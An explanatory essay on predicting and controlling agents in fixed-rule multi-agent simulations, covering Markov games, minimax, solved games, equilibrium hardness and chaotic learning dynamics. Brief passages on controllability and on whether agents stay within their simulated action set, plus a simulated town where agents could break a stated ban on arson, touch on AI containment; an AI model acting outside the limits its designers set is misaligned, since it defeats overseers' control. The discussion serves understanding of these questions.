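# Predicting how AI agents behave together in simulations with fixed rules

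## What does it mean to predict agents in a simulation with fixed rules?

A multi-agent simulation is a computer program in which several agents act in a shared environment. An agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. The environment may be a chessboard, a model of road traffic or a small town with shops and a town hall. Some agents consist of a few lines of code, while others are language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses actions by generating text. Researchers build such simulations to study competition and cooperation, to train agents, and to test them before anyone relies on them.

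Behaviour is easier to forecast in a simulation with fixed rules than in most settings, because a programmer has specified what can happen. Anyone with the code can run the same situation many times, change one thing and run it again, and in small cases work out the result by hand. How predictable this makes the agents depends on what one wants to know about them. Whether someone who can predict the agents can also steer them is a separate question.

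### The Markov game

The standard model is the Markov game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 as the "stochastic game". Kohlberg and Neyman (2015) describe it as play that moves through a finite number of states. At each stage, every player picks an action, and the current state and the actions together determine each player's payoff and the probability of each possible next state. Littman's *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (1994) brought the model into reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards by trial and error. The field's usual mathematical model had included only one learner and treated all other agents as part of the environment.

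A Markov game has these parts:

- a set of players, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states S, and for each player a set of actions;
- a transition rule P(s′ | s, a₁, …, aₙ), the probability that state s′ follows when the players take actions a₁ to aₙ in state s;
- a reward R for each player, which depends on the state and on everyone's actions;
- a discount γ, a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

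Each player tries to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now and r₁ is the reward one turn later.

Littman's example is a simple game of soccer. Two players stand on different squares of a four-by-five grid and one of them has the ball, which makes 20 × 19 × 2 = 760 states. Each turn, both players choose to move north, south, east or west or to stand still, and the program carries out the two moves in random order. A goal is worth one point, and the discount is 0.9 per turn, so a goal ten turns away is worth about 0.35 points now. P is a table with one row for each state and pair of actions, or 760 × 25 = 19,000 rows. *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026) applies the same formalism to a much larger problem, drivers choosing routes through a road network.

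A policy is the rule, usually learned, by which an agent picks an action from what it has observed. It may include chance, in which case π(a | s) stands for the probability of action a in state s. Once every agent has a policy, the probability of any whole history of play follows by multiplication. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) sets out the formula for language-model agents:

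Pr(history) = μ(s₀) × the product, over all turns t, of [π₁(a₁ | sₜ) × … × πₙ(aₙ | sₜ) × P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, a₁, …, aₙ)]

Here μ(s₀) is the probability of the opening state. A simulation has fixed rules when P and R stay the same throughout, whatever the agents do. This fixes P in the formula but leaves every policy π free to vary. Each agent's environment combines P with the policies of all the other agents, so it changes if they learn, even though the rules don't. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI systems in general, arguing that physical laws can remain constant while other actors adapt to a system and change the effects of its actions.

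### Rules the code enforces and rules the agents can break

Suppose robots carry parcels in a simulated warehouse. When a robot tries to drive into a cell that another robot occupies, the code cancels the move. This is an enforced rule, which no robot can break. The robots also receive an instruction to leave the last charging bay free for whichever robot has the lowest battery, but the code lets any robot charge there. An instruction like this, which the code does not enforce, is a stated rule.

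Many simulations mix rules enforced by code with rules that are only stated in text. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated town built for language-model agents. The code blocked voting anywhere but at the town hall, while the ban on arson was only text, and the agents had a working tool for burning buildings.

An enforced rule lets a forecaster exclude some histories whatever the agents' policies are, because it sets some entries of P to zero. A stated rule leaves P unchanged. It affects the forecast only as far as the agents' policies respond to it, and the forecaster doesn't know how they will respond.

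Research on norms in multi-agent systems has long made this distinction, but with different terms that can cause confusion. Researchers in that field call an enforced rule "regimented". *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) describes regimentation as making some of the system's paths inaccessible, whereas sanctions only discourage them. Ghoroghi (2026) explains in *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* that "enforcement" in that literature means catching and punishing violations after the fact. If a program automatically fines agents for breaking a rule, the ban is stated, since agents can break it, but the fine is enforced.

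*Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) notes that blocking all forbidden actions is often difficult or impossible. A simulation can easily block a named action, such as entering a cell, but blocking a lie is much harder because an agent lies using the same "send message" action it uses for every other message.

### Four things one may want to predict

"Can you predict the agents?" is too vague to answer. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) defines the task, for an agent that has finished training, as predicting the probability distribution of any chosen function of the future history, given the current state and action. The function could return the agent's next five actions, which makes the task predicting moves, or whether some event occurs within five steps, regardless of which moves lead to it.

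The most detailed thing to predict is the next move. The final result (who wins, and with what score) is much less detailed, but it is often all one needs. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) gives the example of game developers who want to predict the score of the next match between teams of AI agents, given the line-ups. It argues that when people want novel behaviour from a system, it makes more sense to predict its performance or safety than the full course of its behaviour.

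A third target is the kind of strategy that training will produce, predicted before there is a finished policy to observe. For example, some of Littman's soccer players learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each action and then takes the best one. Q-learning is designed to find policies without any randomness, and in this game every non-random attack has a perfect defence. One can therefore predict before training starts that a Q-learner will end up with an attack that someone can stop completely. When Littman froze the trained players and trained a fresh challenger against each, the Q-learners never scored. But the particular non-random policy a Q-learner would end up with wasn't predictable. One Q-learner beat a hand-written opponent in 76% of games because its defence happened to be perfect against that opponent, while another won only 26%.

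The luckier of those two players had trained by an early form of self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. Its opponent was a second learner with the same design that improved alongside it. The other player had trained against an opponent that moved at random.

Finally, a forecaster can predict what happens to a whole population, such as whether the inhabitants of a simulated town survive or whether traders settle on a high or low price. A forecaster who knows each agent well in isolation could still get the population wrong, because each agent responds to states that the others have created.

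### Knowing the winner without knowing the moves

An observer can sometimes predict the outcome of an agent's actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. In a well-known example from *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the theory of AI, imagines the world chess champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same next move for both in any position. But because he believes Kasparov is the better player, he can make the testable prediction that the game will end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. Similarly, a passenger whose friend is driving to the airport through an unfamiliar city can be confident of arriving without being able to predict a single turn.

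You can't forecast a result just by adding up forecasts of the moves that lead to it. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a site that explains AI theory, shows why with a thought experiment. For each position in a chess game, you write down the probabilities you would give to the next move of Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. You then build "RandomBlue", which draws its moves at random from those probabilities. Your forecast of the next move is always the same for both programs, but you expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. A surprising move from Deep Blue suggests that it has found something you missed, while a surprising move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. With unlimited computing power, the gap between forecasting moves and forecasting results would close, since you could follow every line of play to its end. People can't do that, so they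 rely on what the player is trying to do and how good it is at doing it.

A commenter on *Belief in Intelligence* objected that any thermostat works the same way, since we can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will switch on. Another reader, replying to the companion post *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), pointed out that we can't predict the individual moves of an opponent who plays at random either, but can safely predict that it will lose. I think both are right that predictable outcomes from unpredictable steps are not a special sign of intelligence.

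The example also depends on three conditions. First, the forecaster must know the player's goal, and Yudkowsky claims to know Kasparov's only "within the confines of the chess board". Second, one player must be stronger than the other. If Kasparov meets an equal, knowing that both want to win doesn't help predict who will. Third, the game can't be too simple. Arbital concedes that the best play in a very simple, closed game may be common knowledge, and then the moves are predictable as well as the outcome.

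### Three ways to predict

One way is to derive the result from the rules. This works best in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other side's loss. Any other game is general-sum, and there, as Hu (1998), in *Learning in Markov Games with Incomplete Information*, observes, agents may have reason to cooperate. Take rock, paper, scissors, with 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Let r, p and s be the probabilities with which a player throws each, and let V be the average score the player can guarantee. Then:

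- against rock, p − s ≥ V;
- against paper, s − r ≥ V;
- against scissors, r − p ≥ V.

The left-hand sides add up to zero, so V cannot exceed 0. Setting V = 0 forces r, p and s to be one third each. When both players use these probabilities, neither can gain by changing only its own policy. A set of policies with that property is a Nash equilibrium. A player who throws rock half the time and splits the rest evenly loses a quarter of a point per round on average to an opponent who always throws paper, and that loss measures the policy's exploitability.

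Deriving the agents' behavior from the rules requires the complete transition function P and reward function R, a game small enough to solve, and an assumption about how the agents choose. The assumption is the weakest part. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, but learning agents don't necessarily reach one. General-sum games can also have several equilibria. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, and the rules of the game don't determine which they will do.

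Rerunning the simulation requires the simulator and the agents' actual policies, but no theory. Chung and colleagues note that with a perfect model of the environment, one could compute the exact distribution of future actions and events without training any predictor. In practice, one estimates an event's probability by counting how often it happens across many runs. If the event has probability p, its frequency over n independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For an even chance, that is about 5 percentage points with 100 runs and half a point with 10,000. Rerunning can predict even a superhuman player's moves. According to Arbital's *Vinge's Principle*, anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue, but that claim is about people without machine aid. Someone with a copy of the program and its random numbers can reproduce every move. If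 the agents are still learning, one must rerun the training as well, and nobody can rerun an agent whose underlying model is no longer available.

The remaining option is to extrapolate from measurements, by recording how agents behaved in past runs, fitting a pattern, and applying it to the next case. This requires data and some reason to believe that the new case resembles the old ones, but not a solved game or access to the policies. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* takes a similar approach when it defines unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor can achieve within a given budget. Some error may remain however large the budget is. For example, if an event's true probability is 70%, the best possible forecast still has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21.

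The definition makes predictability depend on the forecaster as well as the agent, and Chung and colleagues measured how much the forecaster's information can matter. They trained MuZero, an agent that plans ahead with a learned model of its environment, on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. They then trained a separate network to predict MuZero's next five actions, and counted a prediction as correct only if all five were right. With the same agent and puzzle, the network succeeded 40% of the time when it saw only the current state and action, and 87% of the time when it also saw the line of play that MuZero had explored most in its planning. Sokoban has no opponent, however, so another agent's plans could not disrupt MuZero's.

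### From prediction to control

Controllability is a designer's ability to bring about a chosen outcome, or rule one out, by setting rules, rewards or training. Control requires more than prediction, though the two are easy to confuse, partly because they depend on each other. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* treats control as the ability to stop a system, reject its decisions and correct its behaviour, and counts predictability as a precondition. Ghoroghi calls mechanism design, the branch of economics that deals with how to bring about a chosen outcome, "game theory run in reverse": the designer starts from the outcome and looks for a game in which self-interested agents will produce it.

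A forecast made under fixed rules applies only to those rules. If a designer dislikes the forecast and changes P or R, the agents may learn to behave differently. To use prediction for control, the designer therefore needs a forecast for every set of rules under consideration.

Enforced rules partly remove the need to predict agents, because they make an action impossible whatever the agents would otherwise do. But they exclude only that action, so a simulated market where theft is impossible can still end with one trader owning everything through legal purchases.

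The rules enforced in a simulation may not hold outside it. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, remarks that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, yet knows it won't reach out and upset the board. The novice is confident because the program has only a short list of possible actions. If an equally skilled program had a longer list, or faced opponents who adapted in new ways, the novice would need a new reason for confidence. We therefore need to ask what predictability under fixed rules lets us conclude about control over the agents and about their behavior elsewhere.

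## When do the rules alone settle the result?

In some games, a forecaster can predict the result from the rules alone. Checkers, for example, ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, whoever the players are. Such results exist for a fairly narrow class of games, those with two players, opposed interests, and few enough positions for a computer to search.

### Working backwards from the end

Put four counters on a table. Two players take turns to remove one or two of them, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The easiest way to solve this game is to start at the end:

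- With one or two counters left, the player to move takes them all and wins.
- With three left, the player to move loses, because taking one leaves two, taking two leaves one, and the opponent wins from either.
- With four left, the player to move takes one, leaves three and wins.

The first player can therefore force a win, and the calculation also gives the winning moves. This method is called backward induction. Let V(s) be the result of perfect play from position s, scored from the first player's side. If the game is over at s, the rules give V(s) directly. If it is the first player's turn, V(s) is the largest value among the positions reachable in one move. If it is the second player's turn, V(s) is the smallest of those values. If dice decide the next position, V(s) is the average value of the possible next positions, weighted by their probabilities.

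According to *Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2015), Ernst Zermelo proved in 1913 that every finite, two-player, zero-sum game in which both sides see everything is solvable. Chess is such a game, so perfect play by both sides would always lead to the same result, though nobody knows which.

### The minimax theorem

Backward induction doesn't work for rock, paper, scissors, because the players move at the same time and neither can respond to what the other has done. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers such games as well. Write one player's payoffs in a table A, with a row for each of that player's actions and a column for each of the opponent's. Let x be the probabilities with which the row player picks rows, and y the probabilities with which the opponent picks columns. The row player's average payoff is then xᵀAy, the sum of xᵢAᵢⱼyⱼ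 over all rows i and columns j. The theorem states that

max over x of (min over y of xᵀAy) = min over y of (max over x of xᵀAy) = v

The left-hand side is what the row player gets after announcing x to an opponent who then picks the most damaging reply. The right-hand side is what the row player gets when the opponent has to announce first. If the players of rock, paper, scissors had to commit to a single action, whoever announced first would lose, so the left-hand side would be −1 and the right-hand side +1. When they can randomise, both sides equal 0, and a player loses nothing by announcing the probabilities.

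The number v is the value of the game. Let x\* be a policy that reaches the maximum on the left. A player using x\* scores at least v on average however the opponent chooses its moves, even if the opponent has studied x\* in advance, provided it can't foresee the random draws. The opponent has a policy y\* that holds the player's average score to at most v, so if both play optimally, the average result is v.

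Shapley's 1953 paper on stochastic games combined this theorem with backward induction for two-player zero-sum Markov games. The value V(s) of a state is the minimax value of a table whose entry for actions a and b is

R(s, a, b) + γ × the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a, b) V(s′)

An infinite game has no last move to work backward from, but because γ is less than 1, we can start with any guess for V and recompute the tables until the numbers stop changing.

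### Exploitability

Most policies are worse than x\*. A policy's exploitability measures how much worse. It is the value of the game minus the policy's average score against the most damaging opponent, or v − min over y of xᵀAy. The earlier player, who throws rock half the time and the other two shapes a quarter of the time each, scores an average of ½ × (−1) + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 1 = −0.25 a round against constant paper, breaks even against constant rock, and wins 0.25 a round against constant scissors. If an opponent mixes these replies, the result is a weighted average of the three, so no mixture does more damage than constant paper. Since the value of the game is 0, the exploitability is 0.25.

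In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks each shape at random a third of the time has an exploitability of zero. But that player also averages zero against an opponent who always plays rock, when always playing paper would win every round. The minimax guarantee is only a minimum average score. How much more a player can score depends on the opponent's strategy, which the rules don't determine.

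### Checkers, Othello and poker

A program can be better than every human at a game that has not been solved. The checkers program Chinook was much stronger than all human players by 1996, eleven years before *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) proved that perfect play leads to a draw. Go programs are also superhuman, but no such proof exists for Go.

Researchers distinguish three degrees of solution. A game is ultra-weakly solved if they know the result of perfect play but not necessarily how to achieve it. In Hex, for example, the first player can force a win, but nobody knows a winning strategy for large boards. A game is weakly solved if researchers also know a strategy that achieves the result from the opening position, and strongly solved if they know one for every legal position.

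Schaeffer and colleagues weakly solved checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions. They worked backwards to compute the exact result of all 39 trillion positions with ten pieces or fewer. They also searched forwards from the opening, through roughly 10¹⁴ positions, until the lines of play reached one of these solved positions. Together, the two steps covered less than one in a million of the game's positions. This was enough because proving that one side can avoid losing requires only one good move for that side at each turn, as long as the proof covers every reply by the opponent.

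For example, Black can open by moving from square 9 to square 13, which gives White seven possible replies. One of them, 22–17, forces Black to capture, and the search showed that the resulting position is a draw. For the other six, the team only had to show that Black gets at least a draw, because White can then do no better than 22–17. The team could therefore prove that the opening leads to a draw without working out whether Black would win against any of those six replies. To finish the proof, they showed that none of Black's other first moves wins.

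In *Othello is Solved*, Takizawa (2023) proved that Othello is also a draw. Othello has about 10²⁸ positions, far more than checkers. Takizawa used an existing program, Edax, to estimate the values of nearly three million positions with 50 empty squares, then picked out 2,587 whose estimates, if correct, would together prove the draw. To check those estimates, a modified Edax solved about 1.5 billion positions with 36 empty squares, searching some 1.5 × 10¹⁸ positions in the process. All 2,587 estimates were correct. The resulting program never loses from the opening position, but Takizawa does not guarantee that it will take advantage of an opponent's mistake, a limitation it shares with the player who throws each shape a third of the time.

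Poker is harder to solve for its size because the players can't see each other's cards. The value of calling a bet with a queen depends on the opponent's whole policy, including how often they would have bet with a king or bluffed with a jack, so the player can't work it out from the rest of the hand alone. In principle, one could list every deterministic strategy in a table and apply the minimax theorem, but even Leduc hold'em, a toy game with six cards, has more than 10⁸⁶ such strategies.

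Bowling and colleagues solved heads-up limit Texas hold'em, the two-player version with fixed bet sizes, with a form of self-play called CFR+. For each decision, the program keeps a running total of its regret for each action, which is how much more that action would have earned than the program's actual play. It then chooses among the actions with positive totals, in proportion to those totals. The program resets any negative total to zero, so it can return to an action that looked bad as soon as that action proves useful. After 1,579 passes through the whole game, which took 68.5 days and 900 core-years of computing, the policy's exploitability was 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand (the big blind is the unit of stakes).

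That solution is inexact, but the error is too small to notice. Bowling and colleagues imagine someone who plays the most damaging strategy against the policy without a mistake, at 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years. Luck makes the result of a single hand vary with a standard deviation of about 5 big blinds, so after those 61 million hands the policy would still have a 1-in-20 chance of being ahead. They therefore call the game "essentially weakly solved".

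They also proved that the dealer's position is worth between 0.0877 and 0.0897 big blinds per hand. This predicts the average result precisely, but it is little help in predicting who will win in a single evening, because the dealer's expected profit doesn't reach one standard deviation of the total winnings until about 3,200 hands have been played.

Pessimistic predictions about solving games have been wrong before. Bowling and colleagues recall that in 1997 two researchers thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Schaeffer and colleagues correctly predicted that Othello would probably be the next popular game to be solved. They estimated that chess has 10⁴⁰ to 10⁵⁰ positions and expected it to remain unsolved for a long time. Takizawa suspects that solving chess will take new theory as well as faster computers.

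### More than one equilibrium

Two warehouse robots must each choose a radio channel without consulting the other. Channel A is clear and channel B is noisy. The robots' rewards are:

| | Robot 2 picks A | Robot 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 picks A** | 2 each | 0 each |
| **Robot 1 picks B** | 0 each | 1 each |

If both use A, neither gains by switching alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Both using B is also an equilibrium, because a robot that switched would get 0 instead of 1. If robot 2 picks A with probability q, robot 1 expects 2q from A and 1 − q from B, which are equal when q is one third. There is therefore a third equilibrium in which both robots pick A a third of the time, since neither can gain by switching alone. On average, they then choose differently in four rounds out of nine and each get two thirds of a point per round.

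The rules therefore allow average rewards of 2, 1 or ⅔. Predicting that both robots will use A because both prefer it adds an assumption about the robots that isn't in the table. Two robots that have already settled on B would have to switch to A together.

Each robot still has a guaranteed minimum. By picking A a third of the time, it gets ⅔ on average whatever the other does. In a zero-sum game, the opponent would gain by holding it to that minimum, so the forecast would be exact. Here the other robot gains nothing by doing so, and the guarantee only narrows the result to somewhere between ⅔ and 2. A robot playing its part of the A equilibrium also gets nothing against one playing its part of the B equilibrium, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game, any optimal policy for one player forms an equilibrium with any optimal policy for the other.

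The rules alone don't always settle the result of a zero-sum game with more than two players. Adding a bystander who loses whatever the robots gain turns the channel game into a three-player zero-sum game with the same problem.

Games typically have many equilibria, as Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues note in *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022). Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026), see no principled way to choose among them that is also feasible to compute. Even when one equilibrium is known, deciding whether the game has another is NP-complete, which means it is as hard as the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check.

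### The difficulty of finding any equilibrium

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise, but his proof doesn't provide a fast way to find one. For a two-player zero-sum game written out as a table, linear programming finds the minimax policies in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the table's size. No known method is always this fast for general-sum games, and finding an equilibrium in them is PPAD-hard even with two players.

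PPAD stands for "polynomial parity arguments on directed graphs". The problem that defines it uses a finite network of points and arrows, too large to write down, in which each point has at most one arrow coming in and at most one going out. A short program computes which points come before and after any given point. One known point has an arrow out but none in. The path from that point can't loop back on itself, because the starting point has no incoming arrow and every other point has at most one, so the path must end somewhere. The task is to find an end, but following the arrows may take exponentially many steps.

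PPAD is the class of problems that can be translated into this task. A problem is PPAD-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. *Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (2026) explains that researchers regard PPAD-hardness as strong evidence of difficulty, though not proof, because the class includes finding the fixed points of continuous functions, which has resisted efficient methods for decades. Lemke–Howson, the standard algorithm for finding two-player equilibria, takes exponential time in the worst case.

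So the hardness rests on the assumption that P (the problems solvable in polynomial time) does not contain PPAD. AI systems overturned or settled many long-standing conjectures in 2026, but this one has been neither proved nor disproved. Proving it would also prove that P differs from NP, since a proposed equilibrium can be checked quickly. On October 6, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on open problems, but Fortnow (2026) points out in *Open No More* that none of them brings the question of P versus NP closer to an answer.

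Later that month, OpenAI announced that its models had disproved another well-known hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*). The hypothesis was that a standard logic problem requires time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. An algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far slower than polynomial, so disproving the hypothesis does not disprove the assumption about PPAD. In late November, Cheval, Horn and colleagues (2026) still used the PPAD-completeness of two-player Nash equilibrium as their point of comparison in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD*, whose results they derived with the help of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

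In *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* (2026), Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues study two-player games in which a strategy consists of d numbers between 0 and 1. A forecaster can look up the payoffs for any pair of strategies but can't inspect the code that produces them, like someone who can only run a simulation. In the worst case, the number of lookups needed to find even an approximate equilibrium of a reasonable size grows almost exponentially with d.

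Their result concerns correlated equilibria, which theorists had long regarded as easier to find than Nash equilibria. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint plan at random and privately tells each player its part, and no player gains by disobeying. For example, the two robots could follow a coin toss that sends both to A or both to B. For games written out as a table, linear programming finds a correlated equilibrium quickly, and Anagnostides and colleagues cite a fast method for Markov games with a fixed number of players and a fixed number of turns. But correlated equilibria include every Nash equilibrium and many other outcomes, so the forecaster has even more possibilities to choose from.

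These hardness results all concern the worst case, and one can solve a game like the robots' by hand. But if the assumption holds, they rule out a fast method that works for every game. Because the agents in a simulation are computer programs too, the results also weaken the common defence that players will eventually find an equilibrium.

### Rules that make the outcome undecidable

With enough time, one could in principle solve any of the finite games above, but this doesn't extend to the trading card game Magic: The Gathering. *Magic: The Gathering is Turing Complete* (Churchill, Biderman and Herrick, 2019) shows how two players can reach a position from which every remaining move is forced, with no hidden information and no chance, and proves that no algorithm can determine the winner for all such positions.

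The proof builds a computer out of cards. Its memory is a row of creatures. Each creature's type represents a symbol, and its toughness (how much damage it can take) represents its distance from the point where the machine is reading. The rules force Alice to cast a spell that lowers every creature's toughness by 2, which kills only the creature at the reading point. Its death triggers a card with an instruction such as "whenever an Aetherborn dies, create a white Sliver", which writes a new symbol. More forced spells then raise and lower the other creatures' toughness, which moves the memory one step left or right.

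The machine can run any program. If the program halts, Alice gets a creature of a missing colour and wins with a card that requires a creature of each colour. If it runs forever, the game is in an endless loop, which the official rules declare a draw. Predicting the result for every such position would mean deciding for every program whether it halts, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this. The construction fits into a tournament-legal 60-card deck. *Riftbound is Turing Complete* (2026) reports a similar result for a newer card game.

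A forecaster can still play a position out and will see Alice win if she is going to. But no method always recognises a draw. Even after a million turns without a winner, the program might halt on the next one. The proof also depends on memory that can grow without limit. A deterministic simulation with fixed memory has finitely many states, so it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and running it for long enough reveals the result. This may not help much in practice, because one kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states.

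## Do learning agents end up where the theory says?

Agents in a simulation usually start with some policy and adjust it according to how well it does against the others, rather than computing an equilibrium in advance. Game theorists call the path the agents' policies take the learning dynamics. This path often doesn't lead to a Nash equilibrium, even in two-player zero-sum games, where the minimax theorem fixes the value and an equilibrium is easy to compute. A forecaster therefore can't always ignore the learning and predict the equilibrium.

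### Matching pennies, round by round

Multiplicative weights is one of the most studied learning rules. After each round, a player multiplies the probability of every action by a factor that grows with the action's payoff, then rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

xⱼ(t + 1) = xⱼ(t) exp(ε uⱼ(t)) / the sum over all actions k of xₖ(t) exp(ε uₖ(t))

Here xⱼ(t) is the probability of action j in round t, uⱼ(t) is that action's expected payoff against the opponent's current probabilities, and ε is the step size, which sets how strongly the player reacts.

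In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Player 1 wins a point from player 2 if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both show heads half the time. Suppose ε is 0.5 and player 1 starts with a 0.6 probability of heads and player 2 with 0.5. Against player 2's even mixture, heads and tails both earn player 1 zero on average, so player 1's probabilities stay the same. Player 2 loses 0.2 on average with heads and gains 0.2 with tails. Player 2's new weights are 0.5 × e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.452 for heads and 0.5 × e^(0.1) ≈ 0.553 for tails, so its probability of heads falls to about 0.45. Tails now earns player 1 slightly more than heads, so player 1 starts shifting toward tails, and the players keep adjusting to each other.

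| Rounds played | Player 1, heads | Player 2, heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 11 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| 14 | 0.84 | 0.53 |
| 18 | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| 23 | 0.04 | 0.56 |
| 28 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| 34 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

The players' strategies circle the equilibrium, moving farther from it each time around. After 14 rounds, player 2's probability of showing heads is back near one half, but player 1's has risen from 0.60 to 0.84. After 34 rounds, player 1 shows heads almost every time.

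### The average settles even though play does not

The players' average behaviour over many rounds is much closer to the equilibrium. To see why, write a for player 1's log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of heads divided by the probability of tails. With ε = 0.5, the update adds 2y − 1 to a in each round, where y is player 2's current probability of heads. Adding up T rounds and rearranging gives

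average of y = ½ + (a after T rounds − a at the start) / 2T

Player 2's average can therefore stay far from one half only if player 1's log-odds keep growing in proportion to the number of rounds. They grow much more slowly, roughly like √(2T), because each circuit takes longer than the one before. In the first 34 rounds, a rises from 0.41 to about 5.0, which puts player 2's average at 0.57, while player 1's is 0.50. Both averages are within about 0.02 of one half after 1,000 rounds and within about 0.007 after 10,000, even though the players keep swinging between almost certainly playing heads and almost certainly playing tails.

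Results of this kind go back to the 1950s, when researchers studied fictitious play, in which each player picks the best response to the opponent's past moves. They showed that in zero-sum games the players' average play approaches an equilibrium. Many later authors called this convergence to equilibrium. Cheung and Piliouras (2019), in *Vortices Instead of Equilibria in MinMax Optimization*, consider that description misleading and give the example of two political parties whose positions are moderate on average but swing between extremes.

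The average is enough to predict the players' long-run winnings, and a designer can also store the averaged policy and deploy it instead of the last one. But the average doesn't help predict what the agents will do on a given day.

### Chaos

The circling itself is still hard to predict, even though the update rule contains no randomness, because small errors grow. A system is Lyapunov chaotic if two almost identical starting points separate at an exponential rate. The Lyapunov time is how long a tiny gap takes to double.

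Cheung and Piliouras measured this through volume. Instead of one starting point, take a small patch of them, plotted by the total payoff that each action would have earned so far. If the patch's volume grows exponentially, some points in it must be moving apart exponentially too. For matching pennies one can do the calculation by hand. Plot the two players' log-odds as a point in the plane. One round multiplies the area of a small patch around that point by

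1 + 16ε² x(1 − x) y(1 − y)

where x and y are the two probabilities of heads. Near the equilibrium this is about 1 + ε², so with ε = 0.5 the area grows by a quarter in every round.

Cheung and Piliouras proved that this exponential growth occurs in every two-player zero-sum game, apart from trivial ones in which each player has an action that is best whatever the other does. Their proof requires small steps (at most 1/512 when each player has two actions) and holds as long as every action keeps some minimum probability. It also shows that some starting points in the patch will eventually reach policies that almost never use one of the actions. No payoff total can change by more than ε per round, so the patch must fit into a box whose volume grows only as a power of the number of rounds. If every point kept the minimum probabilities, the patch would grow exponentially and eventually exceed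 the volume of the box.

The paper concludes that "no meaningful prediction" is possible about day-to-day behaviour. I think that is too strong for a simulation. With a step size ε of 1/512, a patch near the equilibrium of matching pennies takes about 180,000 rounds to double in area, and the players circle the equilibrium more than fifty times in that period. The Lyapunov time grows like 1/ε², so slow learners remain predictable for a long time. Someone who can copy the agents' exact state can also rerun the path, even if it is chaotic.

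An exact copy is hard to get, however, because computers round off at every step in ways that depend on the processor, the compiler and the operating system, as Cheung and Tao (2020) point out in *Chaos of Learning Beyond Zero-sum and Coordination via Game Decompositions*. They quote the machine-learning researcher Ali Rahimi, whose training system's error rate rose from below 25% to about 99.97% after another team changed a default rounding mode. Chaotic learning dynamics in games would amplify the same kind of discrepancy, though Rahimi's system was not itself a game.

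Chaos also occurs outside zero-sum games. Cheung and Tao split any two-player game into a zero-sum part and a common-interest part, in which both players receive the same payoff. Under multiplicative weights, the zero-sum part expands a patch of starting points and the common-interest part shrinks it. If the zero-sum part is large enough, the game is chaotic almost everywhere, and such games make up a positive share of all two-player games.

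Crowds of learning agents can behave chaotically even without direct conflict. Suppose that many drivers choose between two roads, each slower the more drivers use it, and all adjust their choices by multiplicative weights. If x is the share on the first road and b is its equilibrium share, each round changes the log-odds of x by −a(x − b), where a is proportional to both the step size and the number of drivers. When a × b(1 − b) exceeds 2, the drivers overshoot the equilibrium and end up farther from it than before. For b = 0.4, this happens once a passes about 8.3, and at higher values the traffic can become chaotic. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Metaxas and colleagues (2023), in *Chaos Persists in Large-Scale Multi-Agent Learning Despite Adaptive Learning Rates*, proved that chaos persists under a broad class of rules for adapting the step size to the drivers' experience, although a running average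 of the difference in travel time between the two roads still converges for nearly all starting points.

### Learning can imitate almost any process

Learning dynamics, even chaotic ones, might follow a limited number of patterns that a forecaster could learn to recognise. Theorists mostly study this question with the replicator dynamic, the limit of multiplicative weights as the step size shrinks to zero. With one population and a payoff table A, the share xᵢ of strategy i changes at the rate xᵢ((Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx), so a strategy's share grows when it earns more than the average.

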